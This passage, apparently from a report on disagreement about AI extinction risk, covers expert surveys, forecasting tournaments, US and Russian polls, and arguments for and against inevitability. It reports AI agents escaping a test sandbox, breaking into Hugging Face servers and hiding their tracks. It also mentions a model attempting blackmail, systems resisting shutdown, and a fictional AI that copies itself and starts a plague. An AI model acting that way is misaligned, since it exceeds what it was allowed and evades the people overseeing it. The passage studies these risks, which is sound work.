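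Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story about AI. No text had a clear effect on opinions. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, because few people change their view of the world after five minutes' reading and only 87 respondents reached this part of the survey. Despite the paper's title, the results contain no probabilities, and they predate the incidents of 2026.

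### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied transcripts from 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, where guests have hours to explain themselves. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks about AI risk into conclusions and premises, including unspoken ones, and a third model merged the results. The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. They looked for premises that couldn't both be true and picked out the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

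The table compares each kind of premise's share of root disagreements with the share it would have if people disagreed about every kind equally often.

| Kind of premise | Example | Expected share | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Personal AI assistants will block manipulation by hostile AI | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
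| Present or past fact | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Different definitions explain the small remaining part of the difference in figures. Optimists and pessimists disagree about what AI will be able to do and what would happen next, but they mostly accept the same facts about today's AI, and nearly all of them want humanity to survive.

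LeCun argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, that many good AI systems will protect people from bad ones, and that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential disaster. He says permanent control of superintelligence would require software without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and he compares such control to a perpetual motion machine.

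Each argument has a gap. LeCun's historical pattern comes from dangers that people survived and learned from, and Yampolskiy says they couldn't do that with AGI. But Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash either, yet nearly all of them land safely. For the probability of catastrophe to reach 99.99%, the risk has to keep accumulating. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 63% over a century and above 99% over five centuries. If the annual risk falls quickly as people learn, the cumulative risk may never get near certainty, however long the period.

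The podcast study's 7,526 conflicting pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent, and one host chose the guests. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests that the extraction was reliable. The finding about values is not very surprising, because a probability of extinction isn't a value judgement. Values should matter much more when the same people argue about whether a 5% risk is worth taking.

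### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the 2022 tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views tried to find the source of their disagreement. The worried participants were experts on AI or related risks, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for cruxes, here meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible.

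According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

One of the questions the Forecasting Research Institute's study found most useful for explaining the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even knowing the answer would close only about one point of the gap. A reader of the institute's LessWrong post could not tell how hard the test was. Starting new copies when someone deletes one is fairly easy, but breaking into secured computing clusters and running there would take a team of human engineers. Two people could both be right about AI and still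 give different answers because they understood the question differently.

The groups were far closer when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median answer was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. So the sceptics mostly doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century, but they weren't confident that it would turn out well. This broader question changed both the deadline and the event, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

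The participants had heard the other side at length, so not knowing its arguments can't explain much of the gap. *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (Best of AI, 2024), which summarises a Vox article on the project, attributes the gap to different expectations about AI's long-term future and disagreement about who has the burden of proof. This fits what Koçak and colleagues found with a completely different method. However, the institute recruited the 22 participants because they disagreed, and people with such firm opinions may be harder to persuade than most.

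### Technologies or species

Who bears the burden of proof depends on what one compares AI to. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes how optimists compare it to nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug, which all inspired predictions of doom that didn't come true because people dealt with the problems as they emerged. Many worried people instead compare AI to a new and more capable species, and humans have driven many other species to extinction.

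Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of comparison cases can matter. It estimates the chance of an event in the next case as (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2). Suppose a sceptic counts 100 major technologies, none of which ended humanity. Her starting estimate for AI is 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. Suppose her opponent counts ten cases in which a far more capable species arrived, and the weaker species died out in four of them. His estimate is 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. The counts are invented, but both people have applied the rule correctly, and neither has yet considered any evidence about AI itself.

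Both comparisons are biased. The fact that no past technology has ended humanity is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if one had, nobody would be left to count it. The extinction of other species is also weaker evidence of danger than it looks, since none of them had designed its competitor, tested it and chosen what to train it for.

### Speed and goals

Amadori and colleagues, some of whom work for the campaign group ControlAI, sort experts mainly by how fast they expect AI to improve and whether they think people can control superintelligence. Those who expect slower, more limited progress think AI will replace many workers without overturning civilisation. Those who expect superintelligence soon, and think its makers can control it, expect the first country or company to build it to dominate everyone else. Those who expect it soon but think no one can control it fear extinction.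 Someone who gives a low estimate of extinction risk may therefore expect either limited progress or domination by whoever builds superintelligence first.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a strong case for slower progress. He accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery, including algorithms used in their training. But people set the objectives, and he sees no sign of a process that would keep accelerating without human involvement. He compares this to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what numerical objective could have led an optimiser to invent calculus or general relativity.

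This is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is certain, but a weaker reason to think one is improbable, because nobody has shown that AI research requires ideas on the level of general relativity. Much of that research consists of writing code, running experiments and keeping what works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in an essay that CBS News quotes that AI doesn't have to surpass every human ability to become very dangerous, only enough of them. Klainerman himself expects machines to overtake people at more and more tasks.

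The speed of AI progress matters mainly because it determines how many chances people get to correct mistakes. Developers can study many generations of imperfect systems if AI takes thirty years to go from human level to far beyond it, but if it takes one year, they may have to get their systems' goals right almost on the first attempt.

People also disagree about how hard that would be. In the podcast interviews, some optimists argue that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution gave animals theirs. Pessimists answer that developers train a modern system and then try to find out what they have produced, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence supports the pessimists, since his team's job is to find one. But it doesn't show how difficult the problem is, because a solution could be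 two years away or fifty.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how a person can get stuck at an early stage of this argument. His main objection used to be that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks that most of his old objections were "layer-1" arguments, the kind that occur to people first and that specialists answered long ago. Those answers have drawn replies, which have been answered in turn, and Gowers remains undecided. Some intelligent people may disagree just because they stopped at different layers.

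### What the Hugging Face break-in counts for

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, they took control of servers and tried to hide what they had done. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible.

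Coxon said that incidents like this one helped persuade him to speak out. Worried researchers had long predicted that capable systems would break rules, acquire resources and hide what they were doing in order to complete a task, even if nobody gave them a harmful goal. The agents did all three, and they also coordinated, which is one of Irving's four skills.

Security specialists see a more familiar problem. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who says the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. He thinks better security may be a more attainable starting point than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, is more worried, because a large and motivated group of agents will eventually find a way in.

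Anthropic has given both explanations for similar break-ins by its own models. In July it described three of them as failures of operations more than of alignment, because someone had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The explanations are compatible, since a break-in can require both a security lapse and a model that exploits it.

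The incident is strong evidence against the view that AI systems are tools that stay where people put them. It is also evidence about Carlsmith's fourth premise, that deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, though the damage was far below his trillion-dollar threshold. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a more capable system. A sceptic can point out that humans discovered and contained the attack, and a pessimist that OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents.

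People who agree about what the incident shows may still end up further apart. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%, the medians from the adversarial collaboration. If both judge that such a break-in is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, each should double their odds. The expert goes from 20% to 33% and the sceptic from 0.12% to 0.24%, so the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 33.

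## What the public expects, fears and wants

Pollsters have asked the general public about some of the same outcomes, mostly in the United States. Reports on these polls often mix up how likely people think an outcome is, how much they worry about it, and what they want done about it. Someone who gives extinction only a 2% chance might still worry about it a great deal and want strict laws.

### Half of Americans call the destruction of humanity likely

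In late October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". The table gives the results (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025), rounded to whole percentages.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
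| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

Other answers make it doubtful that most Americans expect AI to wipe them out, even though a majority called that likely (last row). At least 24% of respondents must have called it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced to control. In a separate question, 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. In that question, 13% answered "not sure". The five predictions had no such option, so undecided people had to call each one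 likely or unlikely.

Other wordings have produced quite different figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled in early summer 2026 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Extinction is narrower than "destroy humanity", which might include the collapse of civilisation, and registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general. Neither difference obviously explains why the figure is only half as high.

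In mid-September 2026 the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults, for POLITICO, how great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The majority in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) includes the people who chose "moderate", and without them the share is 37%. A person who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably call it moderate, given what is at stake.

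The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think such AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Only 20% in the Yahoo survey thought AI very likely to destroy humanity. But significant harm is much less severe than destruction, and the institute asked people to imagine that nobody takes precautions.

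The newest poll from outside the United States is an online survey of 1,800 adults in Russia, which the pollster Russian Field and the science site Naked Science ran from 3 to 6 November 2026 (Komsomolskaya Pravda, 2026). Of the respondents, 18% said fears that AI could escape human control were definitely justified, 41% said they were probably justified and 31% said they were exaggerated. The two "justified" answers add up to 59%, although the newspaper reports "more than 60%". That share rose with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. The result is not directly comparable with the 63% of Americans who thought loss of control likely, because people can think a fear is justified even when the event is unlikely, as they do about house fires.

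### Why "somewhat likely" is not a percentage

People use phrases like "somewhat likely" for very different probabilities, and the pollsters didn't ask what respondents meant, so the published answers are consistent with very different averages. If "very likely" in the Yahoo survey meant 80%, "somewhat likely" 55%, "not very likely" 20% and "not likely at all" 1%, the average American would put the probability that AI will destroy humanity at about 41%. If the same four phrases meant 50%, 15%, 3% and 0%, the average would be about 16%.

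The lower reading would also explain how people could call two nearly incompatible predictions likely, since they can consistently give each a 15% chance but not a 55% chance.

Pollsters have sometimes asked for a number instead. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes its earlier work on how likely Americans think extinction from AI is by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, so a large group thought extinction very unlikely, but the median was about 15%. The median answer in the Yahoo survey was just about "somewhat likely", so for some people that phrase may mean something like 15%. The comparison is loose because the surveys had different samples, years and deadlines.

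Asking for a number doesn't reveal a precise belief either, since the public gave vastly different answers in odds than in percentages. Most people have probably never had a number in mind and make one up when a pollster asks.

### Deadlines and rankings

Far fewer people express worry about AI when a question sets a deadline or asks them to compare AI with other dangers. On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years, and also asked which threat was most likely to cause human extinction. YouGov has also asked people to choose up to three likely causes, and the YouGov (2025) results for August include answers from 1,128 adult citizens. Two months earlier, YouGov (2025) asked how concerned people were about AI ending the human race.

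| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity at some point | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
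| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

YouGov produced three of these figures (43%, 16% and 53%) within four months. American opinion is unlikely to have swung that much over a summer, so most of the variation probably comes from differences between the questions. Oddly, more people called the destruction of humanity likely in October than had said they were concerned about it in June. People may have become more worried in between, or some may call an event likely when it seems too distant to bother them.

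A ranking measures only how AI compares with other dangers. In August 2025 AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity would still leave it out of their top three if they gave nuclear war 30%, climate change 25% and a pandemic 22%. The 3% who chose a zombie apocalypse give a rough idea of how many answers are careless or jokes.

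Rankings are still useful for tracking change, because the other dangers stay on the list from year to year. In Britain, 5% of people named AI among their top three dangers in 2016, and the share had jumped by 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

### Worry, priorities and everyday use

At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to agree, because respondents only have to think the danger is possible. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

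Far fewer people treat the danger as a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Another 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up roughly nine in ten of all the voters who thought extinction likely. Only about a third of the 6% thought extinction likely, so most of them must have had other reasons for prioritising AI, such as jobs. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 72% worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives.

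SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) is a blog post about why so few people act on that fear. Its example is a march in London in February 2026, the largest AI safety protest yet, which drew around 300 people. The post also notes that Gallup's annual list of Americans' worries doesn't include AI, but that is poor evidence of indifference, since respondents can't choose an item that isn't on the list.

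One explanation is that many people who say extinction is likely don't firmly believe it. Another is that they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take his job and compares the larger danger to the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). No poll has separated these two explanations well.

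Some people who expect AI to cause harm also use it. In the Yahoo survey, 58% of adults had used a chatbot, and 85% of those had found it helpful. Since 53% called the destruction of humanity likely, at least 11% of adults must have both used a chatbot and held that view. The overlap would be about 31% if the two answers were unrelated. These positions can be consistent, because one person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool and has almost no effect on whether AI destroys humanity.

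Regular users of AI tend to be more optimistic about it in general. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected its effect on society to be positive and 27% negative, while 47% of all Americans expected a negative effect. But people who say they know a lot about AI are more likely to fear that it will cause human extinction. In a late 2024 YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults, reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. Both patterns are only correlations, and people who already like AI may use it more.

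Americans are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity than on their own lives. In the Yahoo survey, 47% expected AI to be mostly negative for humanity, but only 32% expected the same for their own lives. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 2,519 adults the same month. About 49% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, and about 35% saw it as that risky for the average American. This may be one reason voters rank the issue so low.

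### What people want done

Americans agree more about rules for AI than about what AI will do. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to set guardrails, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The first question included no trade-off, so the near-unanimous answer shows little about what people would give up for guardrails. The second included slower development, but not lost income or an advantage for China.

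*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important for the country to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Because the question set safety against another goal, the result is better evidence that people would make a real sacrifice for safety. But someone who believes America can be both safe and first might choose "safely" without expecting to lose anything.

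Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the POLITICO poll, 48% wanted to pause it and 31% wanted to continue. The pause option included the claim that AI is already good enough, and the other option included the claim that advanced AI could bring major benefits, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish news article. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably prefer a slowdown if it were offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, which also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

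In early October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About three quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about half of Republicans. People under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. The Russian pattern was the reverse, though the Russians answered a different question. About eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

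People who want the government to act don't necessarily expect it to succeed. CBS News (2026) found in May that two thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to make sure people use AI appropriately. Americans also doubt the companies, and 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. We can't infer from support for a pause how likely people think a catastrophe is, since some may want strict rules because they think it is likely, and others because they think it is unlikely but would rather not take the chance.

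### The public and the experts

The best-known comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2024, Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people in the United States whose work or research concerns AI. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. More of the public (64%) than of the experts (39%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

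The two groups agreed much more about regulation than about what AI will do. Most people in both groups worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far (58% of the public and 56% of the experts).

The public has since become more pessimistic about jobs. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that in June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 5% expected more. The experts' answers date from 2024, so they can't show whether the gap between experts and the public has widened.

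The gap looks much smaller on extinction. The public's median estimate was about 15% in Rethink Priorities' work, and the median AI researcher's was 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey. The comparison is rough because the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment and mostly had no deadline, which should push their figure up relative to the public's. But it suggests that the public and AI researchers disagree less about extinction than about whether AI will make life better in the meantime. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is much lower than both. The LEAP panel, which includes members of the public, allows a better comparison because all these groups can answer the same question.

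### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument that warnings of extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, and then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

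Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about existential ones.

This is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and move it from one danger to another. It is weaker evidence about politicians and newspapers, which have limited time and space. Participants could also rate every risk as highly as they liked. If Hoes and Gilardi had asked them to divide $100 between problems, spending more on preventing extinction would have meant spending less on something else. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage.

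Polls from the autumn of 2026 are consistent with the result, though they may be limited evidence. After weeks of headlines about extinction, Americans still worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and they gave protecting workers about the same priority as keeping AI under human control.

### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

Most Americans noticed the warnings from Anthropic's researchers and the calls for a slowdown that followed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies wanted to slow development. About half of respondents to POLITICO's poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% called them marketing.

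SmarterArticles claims that the warnings "did move the numbers", citing the 63% in the POLITICO poll who saw at least a moderate risk. That figure can't show a change without an earlier poll that asked the same question. It can't be compared with the 53% from the Yahoo survey, because the two polls offered different answer options. That comparison would suggest that fear had risen by ten points, but comparing Yahoo's 20% who called destruction "very likely" with POLITICO's 17% who called it "almost certain" would suggest that fear had fallen. CBS News also polled before and after the warnings, but its published questions from May and September aren't the same.

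Two pollsters did repeat a question. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% after the warnings, so most of the recent change came before them. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That rise could easily be chance. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, assuming the August sample was of similar size, so the margin for the difference is about √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points.

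Neither question mentions extinction. Someone could read Hubinger's estimate, double her own, and still think that AI does more good than harm in her daily life. YouGov's question about AI ending the human race would be a much better test. In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov surveyed were concerned. The figure was 36% in late 2024, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. Because it had already varied by up to ten points before any of the events of 2026, even a large change after September would be hard to attribute to the warnings without several polls from both before and after.

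Other events also make it hard to identify a cause. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, so people may already have reacted to it by the August poll. In Britain, the sudden rise in 2023 followed both the launch of ChatGPT and public warnings of extinction by leading researchers, and the poll can't separate their effects. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. The available polls make a large and immediate shift in Americans' general view of AI unlikely, but they can't show whether the warnings changed how likely people think extinction is.

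## What it means to call an outcome inevitable

Surveys, tournaments and polls all produce probabilities, which leave room for other outcomes. Some well-known writers on AI seem to leave no room. They call an outcome inevitable, or write as if it were, but they make four quite different claims:

- Somebody will build AGI, whatever anyone else decides.
- If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die.
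- AI progress will bring abundance as a matter of course.
- Machines can never match human intelligence, so they can never take control.

These predictions can't all be true, so at least some of the people who are certain about the future must be wrong. If machines can never match people, nobody will build AGI. And the same superintelligence can't both bring abundance and kill everyone.

### Somebody will build it anyway

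Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, argues that nobody can prevent AI from replacing human workers. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course that human choices hardly affect. Their argument has five steps:

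1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, in an order that people discover and can't choose.
2. Once the necessary parts exist, somebody soon puts them together.
3. People can give up a technology only if it has good substitutes or pays off slowly.
4. AI that replaces workers pays off quickly and has no good substitute. A tool that helps a cleaner still needs a cleaner in every room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.
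5. Somebody will therefore build it, and any country that refuses will fall far behind.

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions arrive once conditions allow, citing Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. They argue that restraint works when a technology has substitutes, so countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but they had no alternative to nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

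Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people often have the parts of an invention but don't use it. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, and the Incas loaded their llamas but didn't harness them to pull. Barnett and colleagues could answer that wheels eventually reached Mexico, but Drago objects that a theory which predicts only that things happen eventually can never be wrong. He also thinks they change their claim from all technologies to those with a decisive advantage, which would let them dismiss any technology nobody built as not decisive enough.

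Drago's example of renewable energy weakens their argument more. Governments and investors paid to develop it while coal was still much cheaper, and it can now compete on price. Whether a technology has a good substitute therefore depends partly on what people chose to fund earlier. Drago hopes AI designed to assist workers could become such a substitute, though he admits this would be hard.

The simultaneous inventions show that progress rarely depends on one genius, but little about whether governments could stop an invention, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Bell. Barnett and colleagues have better evidence in failed attempts at control, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American limits on encryption in the 1990s. But a data centre large enough to train the most advanced AI is much harder to hide than a smuggled drawing or a copy of some software,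 at least until training becomes cheaper.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology. A delay would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the danger is building superintelligence before its makers know how to control it.

### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can stop superintelligence. They want an international treaty to stop it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Soares is its president. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their thesis, which is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The argument runs roughly as follows:

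1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers to learn what it will do in a new situation.
2. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals stubbornly, as a chess program pursues a win.
3. The goals will differ from the ones its developers wanted. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and they ended up craving ice cream.
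4. Power is useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence), so a misaligned superintelligence would try to take control, and it would succeed.
5. Developers can't solve the problem by trial and error, because the first failure of a strong enough system would kill everyone.

MIRI's *The Problem* adds that developers can't simply remove the dangerous trait, because the persistence that makes a system good at long tasks would also make it resist correction or shutdown.

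Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what the world would do beforehand. Engineers can pause AI training, test the results and change course, which no one could do with evolution. They could also use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. That may be so, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is capable enough to help and still safe enough to use.

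The book includes a long story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a plague. Kraus points out that each obstacle Sable gets past is also a place where people could build a stronger defence. He finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI is behind the plague. The Hugging Face break-in makes this even less plausible, although OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents as the attackers.

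The founders of Mechanize make a harsher criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They reject the comparison between AI training and evolution because evolution can act on a brain only through the genes, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also doubt there will be a sharp line between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI strong enough to do so. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range, where people can still correct mistakes.

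Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares treat cases such as a model that tried blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives. The critics reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a superintelligence with human vices would not be reassuring. Barnett and colleagues also say that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't expect people to, since a system too weak to win has a reason to behave. By that reasoning, good behaviour by today's models can't count for or against the theory.

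Critics outside the AI safety community want to know how the killing would happen. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026, the computer scientist Eric Xing says that assembling a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order, and usually fails. He wants policy to rest on a chain of physical evidence. Soares thinks such details are irrelevant because a superintelligence would find methods that no human has imagined. The same dispute divides the book's reviewers. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on premises they don't fully explain. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply, agrees that details matter but prefers critics who keep the big picture in view.

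The introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they call "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" in *Resources for Introduction*, explains why they think they can skip the details. *Book Review*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, quotes a passage saying that nobody can predict the timing or the exact events, but that the overall result is an "easy call". Some predictions do work this way. Nobody can predict the moves when a grandmaster plays a beginner, but it is easy to predict who will win. However, that prediction is easy because people have watched thousands of such games, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity.

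### "Everyone dies" and "the most likely outcome"

The book's title makes extinction sound certain, but Soares told CNN only that he thinks it is "the most likely outcome", which allows for survival. The most likely outcome can have a probability below one half, as a forecaster's most likely year for AGI can, though Soares surely means a higher probability than that.

*The Problem* calls extinction the default outcome, and MIRI's leaders put its probability at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky gave the journalist Kevin Roose a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI, a figure with no stated condition.

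People who repeat the claims often leave out the condition that somebody builds superintelligence. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* sets Yudkowsky's near-certainty beside Hinton's 10% and calls them different numbers for the same claim. But Hinton estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, while the book's thesis is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. They have encouraged this reading by saying that superintelligence will "predictably be developed at some point". But they also call for a treaty to prevent it, which would be pointless if they thought nobody could.

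The words "with present methods" are just as easy to drop. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sympathetic to the thesis when it includes them, but objects that the book slides between the versions with and without them. Suppose a superintelligence built with present methods has a 95% chance of killing everyone, and one built with much better methods has a 20% chance. If there is a 30% chance that the better methods come first, the risk from superintelligence is

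(70% × 95%) + (30% × 20%) = 72.5%.

Leaving out three words adds more than twenty percentage points.

### Certain if built, uncertain overall

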